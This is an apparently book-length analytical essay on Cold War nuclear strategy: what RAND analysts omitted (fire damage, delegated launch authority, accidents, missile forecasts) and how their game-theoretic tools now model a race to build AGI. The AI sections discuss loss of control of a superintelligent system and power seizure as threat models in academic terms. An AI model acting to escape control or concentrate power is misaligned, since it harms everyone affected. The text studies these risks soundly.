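Historians have made similar arguments. David Rosenberg, who studied declassified military records, doubts that RAND's ideas governed the war plans of the 1950s, which grew out of SAC's target lists and its demands for weapons to destroy those targets. Bruce Kuklick doubts that such ideas governed policy more generally, and argues that officials often used them to justify decisions they had made for other reasons.

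Kaufmann's briefing is a partial exception to Kuklick's view. After McNamara adopted counterforce, military planners produced a new war plan in 1962 that gave the president options to attack Soviet forces without attacking cities. Hitch's budget system fits Kuklick's view less well, because it changed how the Pentagon compared weapons before deciding what to buy.

In *New Sources of Strategy*, Freedman and Michaels (2019) accept that civilians became more important, first in framing the nuclear debate and then in influencing its outcome, but they warn against assuming that the strategists shared one approach or a clear purpose. Brodie doubted the value of bombing cities, while Wohlstetter's air-base team accepted the Air Force's targets and looked for the cheapest way to reach them. SAC could therefore adopt the team's refuelling system without removing any cities from its target list.

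## What the strategists left out, checked against archives and measurements

The strategists left some things out of their calculations because nobody could measure them, such as how a Soviet leader would behave in a crisis. Analysts and officials left out others that they could have estimated at least roughly. Governments have since declassified many of the records, and weapons experts have learned more about what the bombs would do, so researchers can now check how much several of the omissions mattered.

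### Fire

A nuclear explosion crushes buildings with a wave of compressed air, and its heat sets fires. Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford University, found that American war planners calculated the blast damage but ignored the fires. Eden (2004) argued in *City on Fire* that this let them demand far more weapons than they needed.

Planners usually defend leaving out fire by saying that it is unpredictable. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the Senate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explained that the extent of a fire depends on the weather and building construction. Planners who wanted to be sure of destroying a target therefore counted only the blast and treated any fire damage as a bonus.

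Fire could destroy a much larger area than blast. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes a one-megaton bomb exploding 8,000 feet above the ground, with a blast that would destroy ordinary houses out to 7 kilometres, where the pressure falls to 5 pounds per square inch. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, estimated that the same explosion in clear weather could start a mass fire out to 12 kilometres. In a mass fire, a whole district burns at once and draws in winds that can reach hurricane force.

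The 7-kilometre blast circle covers about 154 square kilometres and the 12-kilometre fire circle about 452, nearly three times as much. At 2,000 people per square kilometre, about 308,000 would live inside the blast circle and 905,000 inside the fire circle. Some studies estimate deaths as the number of people inside the 5-pound blast circle. Postol thought the heat and gases of a mass fire would probably kill anyone unprotected inside it, and that counting fire could raise estimated deaths two to four times. He also called the fire's radius highly uncertain. If it were only 9 kilometres, the fire would still cover about 65 per cent more ground than the blast circle.

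Fire becomes more important as bombs become more powerful. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, as Brodie knew in 1946. The distance for a given amount of heat grows with the square root, ignoring absorption by the air. A one-megaton bomb has roughly 64 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast reaches about four times as far and its heat up to eight times as far. The methods planners had developed for atomic bombs therefore left out much more of the damage when they used them for hydrogen bombs.

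Burr (2004) reports in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* that Eden traced the planners' focus on blast to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts had a numerical system that predicted blast damage well, and they refined it with nuclear tests. Flames would have spoiled the blast measurements, so the testers made the test houses hard to burn. Postol lists white paint to reflect the heat, metal blinds, and the absence of gas and electricity lines. The tests therefore kept improving the data on blast but produced very little on fire.

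RAND's analysts knew about the fires. In their 1952 report on the hydrogen bomb, Brodie, Hitch and Plesset wrote that a five-megaton bomb would probably cause a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion. Burr notes that RAND's later work nonetheless tended to reinforce the emphasis on blast.

The omission came up again in November 1960, when George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and President Eisenhower's science adviser, visited SAC headquarters to examine the first combined American plan for nuclear war. He reported that the planners had measured damage only by blast, and that their standards led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing had frightened the devil out of him. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that even the damage at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard. But Eisenhower was about to leave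 office. In June 1961 the planning staff dismissed the objection, writing that firestorms "may or may not occur".

In 1983 Harold Brode, a physicist who had worked at RAND, and his colleague Richard Small reported that experts could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. The war planners stopped the research in the early 1990s. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planners' deputy director, told Eden that "fire is gravy".

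Zimmerman disputed Eden's account in a review titled, like her book, *Whole World on Fire*. He objected that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires before the 1980s and accused her of alleging a conspiracy. *Physics Today* printed Eden's reply with letters from Brode and Lewis (2005). Eden wrote that she had argued against a conspiracy and had blamed entrenched ways of thinking. Brode doubted there had been a conspiracy but agreed with Eden that earlier research on fire might have changed the planning.

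Zimmerman (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, admitted that he had misstated Eden's example but still thought it unfair. She had imagined a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, but he calculated that the height equivalent to that of the Hiroshima explosion was about 5,000 feet. A bomb that explodes too low destroys a smaller area by blast, which makes fire look more important. His objection does not affect the comparison between 7 and 12 kilometres, because both figures are for an explosion at 8,000 feet.

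Zimmerman was right that planners in 1960 could not have calculated a reliable radius for fire damage. But they could have used a high and a low estimate, as RAND's analysts did for the size of a Soviet attack. Instead, they chose to count fire damage as zero. This was a cautious assumption for an officer who had to be certain of destroying a factory, but not for an official deciding how many warheads were enough or estimating how many people a "limited" attack would kill.

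Counting deaths from fire could have halved the number of warheads McNamara needed for assured destruction. In his table, which counted blast alone, 100 delivered warheads would destroy more than half of Soviet industry but kill only 15 per cent of the population, so meeting his standard took about 200. If fire had doubled the deaths to 30 per cent, 100 would have been enough.

Smoke from the fires could also affect countries far from the war by blocking enough sunlight to cool the climate and damage harvests for years (a "nuclear winter"). However, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found great uncertainty about how much smoke there would be and how high it would rise.

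### Accidents and command

In 1946 Brodie wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to be free to act if an attack had killed the government. Eisenhower adopted a version of this idea. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in air defence in the mid-1950s and later agreed to broader ones. Burr reports that guidelines from May 1957 led to detailed instructions in late 1959. These allowed the commanders of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, to respond to certain attacks with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president.

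The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that the 1959 instructions mainly covered a first strike that cut the president's communications. The documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* gives the Joint Chiefs' orders to SAC's commander for use if officers had confirmed through approved procedures a nuclear attack on the United States and could not contact the Joint Chiefs. Censors have removed the text on what he could do next.

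Ellsberg had come across the arrangement while studying the Pacific forces for RAND in 1959 and 1960. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled learning that Eisenhower had delegated authority to the commander in the Pacific, who had delegated it to officers below him. Radio contact between Washington and Hawaii failed for part of most days, so an officer could have been cut off in a crisis even if no attack had occurred. The declassified papers confirm that Eisenhower gave authority to senior commanders but are less clear about how far down it went, so that part of the story depends more on Ellsberg's memory.

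Delegating authority to use nuclear weapons makes retaliation more certain, which in theory strengthens deterrence, but it also gives more people the chance to make a mistake. If ten officers had the authority and each had a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in any year, the chance of at least one misuse over thirty years would be about 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody had good estimates. A study that counted only the benefit to retaliation would still have favoured delegating to as many officers as possible.

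The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for such mistakes in military records and published what he found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

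Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Nothing exploded, and the air defence command realised that the report was false.

Both incidents involved equipment meant to make the country safer. Schelling's model of false alarms allowed for a warning system that mistakes one thing for another, but it treated each side's chance of error as a single number. Sagan's cases show why that number would be hard to find. An engineer could test the alarm in Duluth and the fighters at Volk Field separately without finding the fault between them. The cases also support a more optimistic reading, since people noticed the errors in time, but it is hard to know how much of this was luck rather than good design.

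In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, argued that analysts had compared the two sides' surviving weapons while paying too little attention to whether anyone could still order their use. A Soviet attack on relatively few headquarters and communications sites might have prevented organised retaliation even if most of the missiles survived. The idea was not new to RAND, since receiving a decision to retaliate was one of Wohlstetter's six hurdles. But it was easier to calculate how many silos would survive than how a damaged government would behave, and the Safeguard experts of 1969 argued mostly about silos.

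RAND did study accidents early. In 1958 the sociologist Fred Iklé and his colleagues Gerald Aronson and Albert Madansky wrote a RAND report on accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions. They considered mechanical failures, human errors and deliberate acts by disturbed people, and recommended safeguards including coded locks on the weapons. The United States later fitted such locks.

They also had to estimate the chance of something that had never happened. If crews have moved bombs 10,000 times without a nuclear explosion, the true chance per movement could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record and a 95 per cent chance of at least one explosion in the next 10,000 movements. A good safety record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

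Roberta Wohlstetter, a RAND historian and Albert's wife, studied the failure of warning in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). American codebreakers had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack. The relevant signs seemed obvious afterwards, but at the time they were mixed in with many irrelevant and contradictory reports, which she called noise. She concluded that better intelligence could not guarantee that a government would recognise an attack in time, which was a strong argument for forces that could survive a surprise attack.

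These studies show that RAND's methods could deal with accidents. The methods could not produce a trustworthy probability of accidental war, but an analyst did not need one to recommend a lock. The people who used the locks decided what happened to them. Blair said that during his service the codes on Minuteman missiles were set to eight zeros so that entering them would not delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. If Blair was right, SAC had the safeguard civilians wanted and chose not to use it.

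### How many missiles did the Soviet Union have?

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 by 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the country, American intelligence had reduced its estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The usual count of launchers deployed at the time is four, at the northern site of Plesetsk.

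This was a serious error, although it affects some of RAND's work more than the rest. In 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman had calculated that destroying over 80 per cent of the strategic bombers would take about 150 Soviet missiles, so four could not have come close. SAC's bases were still as fragile as RAND said, but the Soviet Union did not yet have the missiles to exploit this, and its bombers would have given more warning. The advice to protect the force was good preparation for the late 1960s, but "the delicate balance of terror" was a misleading description of how close the United States was to disaster in 1961.

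In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Wohlstetter offered some excuses for the forecasters. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had tried to make the missile programme look bigger than it was. American intelligence had also underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as it had overestimated the number of intercontinental ones. Wohlstetter noted that he had always opposed judging forces by bomber or missile gaps. RAND's 1956 report supports him, since it called such comparisons irrelevant to deterrence.

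Wohlstetter argued mainly against a popular theory of the arms race. According to this theory, American planners always exaggerated future Soviet forces and built enough weapons to meet the worst case, which forced the Soviet Union to respond, and both sides' forces grew without limit. The theory's supporters included York, Rathjens and Panofsky, who had opposed Wohlstetter over Safeguard.

To test the claim about exaggeration, Wohlstetter collected 51 long-term forecasts from the secretary of defense's annual statements between 1962 and 1971. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure, which he compared with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the date it covered.

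| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as share of actual number | Forecast growth as share of actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% | not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% | not given |

The last column is a harder test because it excludes missiles that were already in place or under construction, which the forecasters knew about. Suppose there are 600 of these, the forecast is 800, and the actual total turns out to be 1,200. The forecast is two-thirds of the actual total, but it predicted only 200 of the 600 new missiles, or one-third.

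Even the high figures were too low in 42 of the 51 cases. The February 1962 forecast was more accurate. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 intercontinental missiles by mid-1967, and the actual number was about 570, above the middle of the range. Later forecasts were much less accurate, and Wohlstetter found no sign that officials learned from their mistakes.

He suggested that they had attributed an American idea to Soviet leaders. Many American experts thought about 200 missiles were enough to destroy the other side's cities, so when the Soviet force reached roughly that size in 1964–65, they assumed it would stop growing. The Soviet Union eventually built more missiles than the United States. Strategic theory in general is open to this mistake, because an analyst who works out the sensible policy for an opponent may be describing only what he would do in its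 place.

Wohlstetter also questioned whether an overestimate would cause an arms spiral. A 1958 National Planning Association study had described a scenario in which the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might build half a million in reply. He pointed out that half a million missiles would have cost more than the American economy produced in a year. Long before building that many, a government would decide to spend the money elsewhere. An exaggerated threat may also discourage a response by making it look futile, which was one of McNamara's reasons for not building a heavy missile defence. Wohlstetter added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply since 1961.

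His figures refute the claim that the United States *invariably* overestimated Soviet forces, but they are weaker evidence against the broader idea that each side's weapons encouraged the other to build more. The 51 forecasts overlap, and many of them missed the same Soviet build-up, so they are not 51 independent tests. They also begin in 1962, after the missile gap had disappeared. Kennedy had already accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris programmes in early 1961, when many officials still believed in the gap.

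American forecasts do not show why the Soviet Union built so many missiles. It may have been reacting, after a delay, to the large American force of the early 1960s by trying to catch up. McNamara had a reason to prefer low forecasts, because he was resisting requests for more American missiles. RAND had no method that could have settled what Soviet leaders intended, but analysts could have considered a wider range of Soviet forces and given small forces as much attention as large ones.

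### Bargaining in Vietnam and in the statistics

The United States tried out coercive bombing in Vietnam with Rolling Thunder, a campaign of air attacks on the North that ran from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. American aircraft struck a limited set of targets at first, and the United States gradually expanded the list and paused the bombing several times to let the North Vietnamese government respond. The aim was partly to make that government stop supporting the war in the South by showing that worse was to come. This resembles Schelling's idea of using the threat of further pain to bargain.

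North Vietnam did not give in. It spread out its fuel and factories, repaired its roads and sent more men south. American officials had hoped that each pause would look like an offer, but the North Vietnamese could use it to rebuild.

Schelling's own part was small. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), John McNaughton, a Pentagon official and a friend of Schelling's, asked him in 1964 what kind of bombing would work. The two men could not come up with much, even though Schelling was the leading theorist of coercion. He thought the bombing should last no more than about three weeks, because if it had not succeeded by then it never would. This was better advice than the government followed.

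The political scientist Robert Pape compared Rolling Thunder with the bombing of 1972 in *Bombing to Win* (1996). In the 1960s the communists were mainly fighting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, so bombing could do little to stop it. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition. Bombing helped defeat the invasion, and North Vietnam signed an agreement in January 1973. Pape concluded that bombing works when it prevents an enemy from achieving its military aims, and that hurting civilians or threatening to hurt them later rarely does. But by 1972 the United States was also withdrawing and had dropped some of its demands, so North Vietnam had less to concede.

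Ellsberg's arithmetic of blackmail can account for the failure of Rolling Thunder. Suppose North Vietnam's leaders rated the loss of the South at 100 and the harm from the bombing at 40. They should then resist even if they are certain that the bombs will fall. The calculation is correct, but it would have helped American officials only if they had known both numbers beforehand. After a failure, anyone can say that the victim cared more than expected, and a theory that can explain every result this way gives little guidance about the next case.

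Since then, political scientists have used statistics to test whether nuclear weapons help governments win disputes. Matthew Kroenig's "Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve" (2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more warheads achieved its main aims a little over half the time, and the side with fewer did so in about one case in six. Kroenig argued that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so it is more likely to win Schelling's contest of nerves.

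In the same issue of *International Organization*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) reached a different conclusion in "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail". They studied more than 200 threates made between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from the target, and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get their way than states without them. They argued that nuclear weapons are good for deterrence but poor for compellence. In their view, a nuclear threat over territory or a captured ship is hard to believe because using the weapons would do the attacker great harm for little gain.

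Both results could be true, because the two studies measured different things. Kroenig counted crises in which a state might succeed just by keeping what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only explicit demands for change, most of them made by states that had no nuclear weapons. A large arsenal might help a state stand firm against another nuclear power without helping it take anything.

Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it appears. His 52 observations are the two sides of 26 pairs of states, and some pairs came from the same crisis. One side's victory usually goes with the other's failure, so the observations are not independent. Reclassifying a few cases could change the result, and the coding is debatable. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, counts as an American victory, but Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

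Sechser and Fuhrmann's larger sample has a different weakness. It includes only disputes in which a government made a threat, and governments do not make threats at random. Suppose a nuclear power wants something in each of 100 disputes, and 60 opponents give way before it threatens them. If it threatens the other 40 and succeeds with eight, its success rate is 20 per cent, even though it got what it wanted in 68 of the 100 disputes. Nuclear weapons may have had most of their effect in disputes that were settled before any threat and so were left out of the sample. But it is equally possible that the opponents in those disputes gave way for other reasons, and neither data set can show which.

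The available evidence does not justify confidence that extra warheads help a state win a crisis. It therefore gives little support to any strategy that relies on winning crises, including Kahn's idea of escalation dominance.

### The choice of values

Some critics thought correcting the numbers would not be enough, because the strategists' methods hid moral and political choices. Philip Green, a political scientist, made this case in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*. He wrote that an analyst has to know what Americans value, and how much, to call deterrence "rational". Nobody knew how to put a number on national survival, and an analyst who assigned one anyway was presenting a political preference as a calculation.

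Green criticized Kahn most harshly. He complained that Kahn gave estimates ranging from 2 to 90 million dead without a clear principle for choosing between them, so no other researcher could repeat his work. He also quoted Kahn's admission that his team "did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study". A survivor who is hungry, ill from radiation and without a doctor may die even though none of these would have been fatal alone. Kahn's methods did not prevent him from considering such combinations, and he could at least have tested how much worse the results became if several assumptions failed together.

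Green's criticism of Schelling was more respectful. In one of Schelling's experiments, two people who could not communicate each divided 100 dollars into two piles, and they kept the money only if their divisions matched. Both often chose an equal split. Schelling took this as support for the idea that opponents in a war can find obvious limits. Green replied that the players shared a culture and had nothing against each other, so they had largely agreed before the experiment began. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments with players he had made hostile and reached much more pessimistic conclusions. Green's objection is a good one against applying the result to Soviet and American leaders, although Schelling needed only to show that people can coordinate without talking.

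Rapoport was more concerned with what this way of thinking did to the people who practised it. A strategist takes each side's aims as given and asks how to achieve them. Rapoport thought conscience should come in earlier, when people decide whether the aims are worth pursuing and whether some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. A payoff matrix has no separate place for such a judgment. An analyst can give the destruction of a city a very large negative number, but a large enough gain can still outweigh it.

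Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, studied the strategists' language by attending a summer course on nuclear weapons in 1984 and then spending a year among defence specialists. In "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987), she described how expressions such as "collateral damage", meaning dead civilians, obscured the victims. She enjoyed using the language, but the better she spoke it, the harder she found it to express her objections. The nearest equivalent to "peace" in the specialists' vocabulary was "strategic stability", and when she used ordinary words, they treated her as ignorant.

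Cohn's account is one person's experience of specialists in the 1980s, not of the founders at RAND. The early strategists were often blunt. RAND's 1952 report called hydrogen bombs "killers and fantastically destructive", and Kahn listed 160 million deaths in a table. Still, her argument fits the mathematicians' Cold War Game, in which players saw deaths only as percentages and used nuclear weapons freely.

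The strategists answered that refusing to calculate was also a moral choice. Kahn had made this argument about shelters, and Wohlstetter made a version of it about targets. He pointed out that many opponents of counterforce considered weapons aimed at cities relatively harmless, because neither side would need to keep building once it had enough. They worried more about weapons aimed at other weapons and about efforts to protect civilians. Wohlstetter found this perverse because, he wrote, if war came, most people would want it to destroy as little as possible.

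This is a strong reply to critics who accepted deterrence and only wanted a smaller force, since they too were threatening to kill millions of people. It is less effective against Rapoport, who objected to the threat itself, and it does not answer Green's complaint that readers could not see where values had entered the analysis. Systems analysis could not determine how many Soviet civilians an American government might justifiably kill, even with better data. But the analysts could have compared the deaths each option would cause, alongside its cost in dollars. Wohlstetter's air-base team ranked its systems by the cost of destroying Soviet industry and left the people living around the factories out of the comparison.

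## Formal models of an AI race

Researchers now apply the strategists' tools to an AI race, a competition between companies or states to be first to build a more powerful AI system. Most of their models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The main danger in these models is usually an accident in which a developer in a hurry loses control of its system, harming the winner as well as the losers.

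### Safety for speed

Later researchers built on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. It models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team receives a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

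A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the two effects balance at

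safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less. If μ is 1.5, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.75, and five such teams choose 0.3.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to races in which μ is 1.5. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
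|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised the authors. When capabilities are public, the leader worries that the runner-up will overtake it by cutting safety. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by going just below 0.2, and it would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting corners, and it would have to go lower still if its lead were smaller.

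Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that teams choose their level of safety once and cannot stop, make an agreement or respond to what a rival does later. They can therefore use information to judge how close the race is, but not to check that a rival is keeping a promise, which is its main use in arms control.

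### RAND's two countries

RAND returned to the subject with the prisoner's dilemma, the game Flood and Dresher had devised there in 1950. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

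A country that accelerates alone improves its expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30 per cent, so that accelerating alone gains 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two possible costs.

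| Outcome | Cost of 10 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| Only the other accelerates | 34 | 24 |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. When the cost is 20, it prefers the baseline if the other country also keeps to it, but it still accelerates if the other accelerates. It would choose the baseline only if it were more than 80 per cent sure that the other would too. We can therefore infer little about how easily the two countries could cooperate from the fact that they are playing a coordination game.

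Mutual acceleration is stable in both columns because the model makes the simplifying assumption that one country's acceleration brings the whole cost, so the second country adds no danger by joining in. If joining in raised the cost by more than 16, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change, along with equal payoffs for the two countries, shared beliefs about the risk, and the absence of companies and other states.

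They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and a country that cheats will face an accelerating rival from the next round onwards. Ignoring any profits before AGI arrives, cheating gains the country 16 only if AGI arrives in that round, so it is worth 1.6 on average. The country then loses 10 in the race that follows, which gives a country that would have accelerated in the one-shot game a good reason not to.

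The agreement holds only if cheating is caught quickly. If detection takes ten rounds, the chance that AGI arrives before then is 65 per cent, cheating is worth 10.4, and the agreement fails. Even with prompt detection, it fails once the chance of AGI in the next round passes 62.5 per cent. Alchian defected in round 99 for a similar reason.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, and it is neutral in that anyone can insert their own values for A, B and c. But because the model has a single prize and a single cost, it measures the death of millions and the loss of a market on one scale. Green and Rapoport had objected to this in the 1960s.

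### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against those who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They accepted two assumptions behind that view, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

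On those assumptions, they argued, a race endangers everyone in it. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's constitution. A government that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning, so the game would be a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

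Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint against a racer. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. In the RAND example with a cost of 20, the threshold was 80 per cent. A government that put the chance at one-half would therefore hold back in the first game and race in the RAND one, although both are stag hunts.

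The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also dispute the view that racing is a dominant strategy. They caution readers to focus on the order of the payoffs in their tables and put little weight on the numbers. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but the trust a stag hunt requires also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's claim that the inspection of an agreement could be "far from perfect" therefore relies on the size of the gap between 10 and 1, not just on which number is larger.

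Their third danger, an extreme concentration of power, may also matter less than they suppose. Citizens have good reason to fear it, but a leader who expects to hold that power may not see it as a loss.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious government could still choose to build a superintelligence. In it, American leaders believe they have a 90 per cent chance of controlling one. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control themselves. They therefore accept a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

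Inspections can reveal military secrets as well as cheating. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, since such a project would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. They concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to detect. Companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, so inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden project from a commercial one.

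The political scientist James Fearon disputes the military assumption, arguing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, coming second is much less dangerous. Raising B from 20 to 80 in the RAND example lowers the gain for accelerating alone from 16 to 4, and any loss from catastrophe above 4 would then make mutual restraint stable.

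### When the rival is already racing

Abraham and colleagues' countries decide whether to race. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, examined a later choice, when two states are already racing and each must decide whether to deploy an AGI that may be unsafe. Tan, a finance scholar, gave the state that deploys first (the leader) and the other state (the follower) these payoffs when the winner takes everything:

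leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, D is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's investment. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two payoffs. Leading is therefore better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

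Let π be 80 per cent, V 100, D 1,000 and I 10. The leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if V is above 262.5, but fear of a rival leads a state to deploy whenever V is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states act against their own interests without deterring them from deploying.

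The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following and omits the case in which nobody deploys. In the example, each state would get 0 if both waited, which is much better than −130. A state would deploy only because it expected its rival to. Both deploying is the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and Tan's result explains why two states already in it would stay there, but it does not show that they could never leave.

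The omission also weakens his contrast with nuclear deterrence. Tan argues that a larger D does discourage a nuclear first strike, because a country that waits survives. He is assuming that the enemy also waits, but in his AGI case the follower waits while its rival deploys. If both nuclear powers expected an attack, as in Schelling's model, waiting would be dangerous for them too. Tan's better argument is that a second-strike force gives the enemy a reason to wait, and nobody has an equivalent threat against a state about to deploy AGI.

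He extends the model to states that trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. If a government thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it sees a further benefit of 100 from deploying first, which is ten times the investment. It would then deploy even if the technology were worth nothing. This effect grows with D, so the government most afraid of a catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about whose AGI is safer.

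Tan revised the paper in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and proposed two main remedies. One is to make the leader liable for a catastrophe, up to 2D, because the other state suffers as well. The other is to share the prize, and under the formulas in the first draft, the loser in the example above would have to receive about 49 per cent of it.

Either remedy would change the incentives in theory. But liability for the ruin of two countries would exceed what any developer could pay, and Tan accepts that nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster. In his model, the winner also becomes too powerful for the loser to enforce a promise to hand over half the prize.

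Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. This follows if the accident only makes D look larger. An accident that convinced each government that the other was now frightened could have more effect, because each would then expect the other to act differently.

### Companies that can slow down

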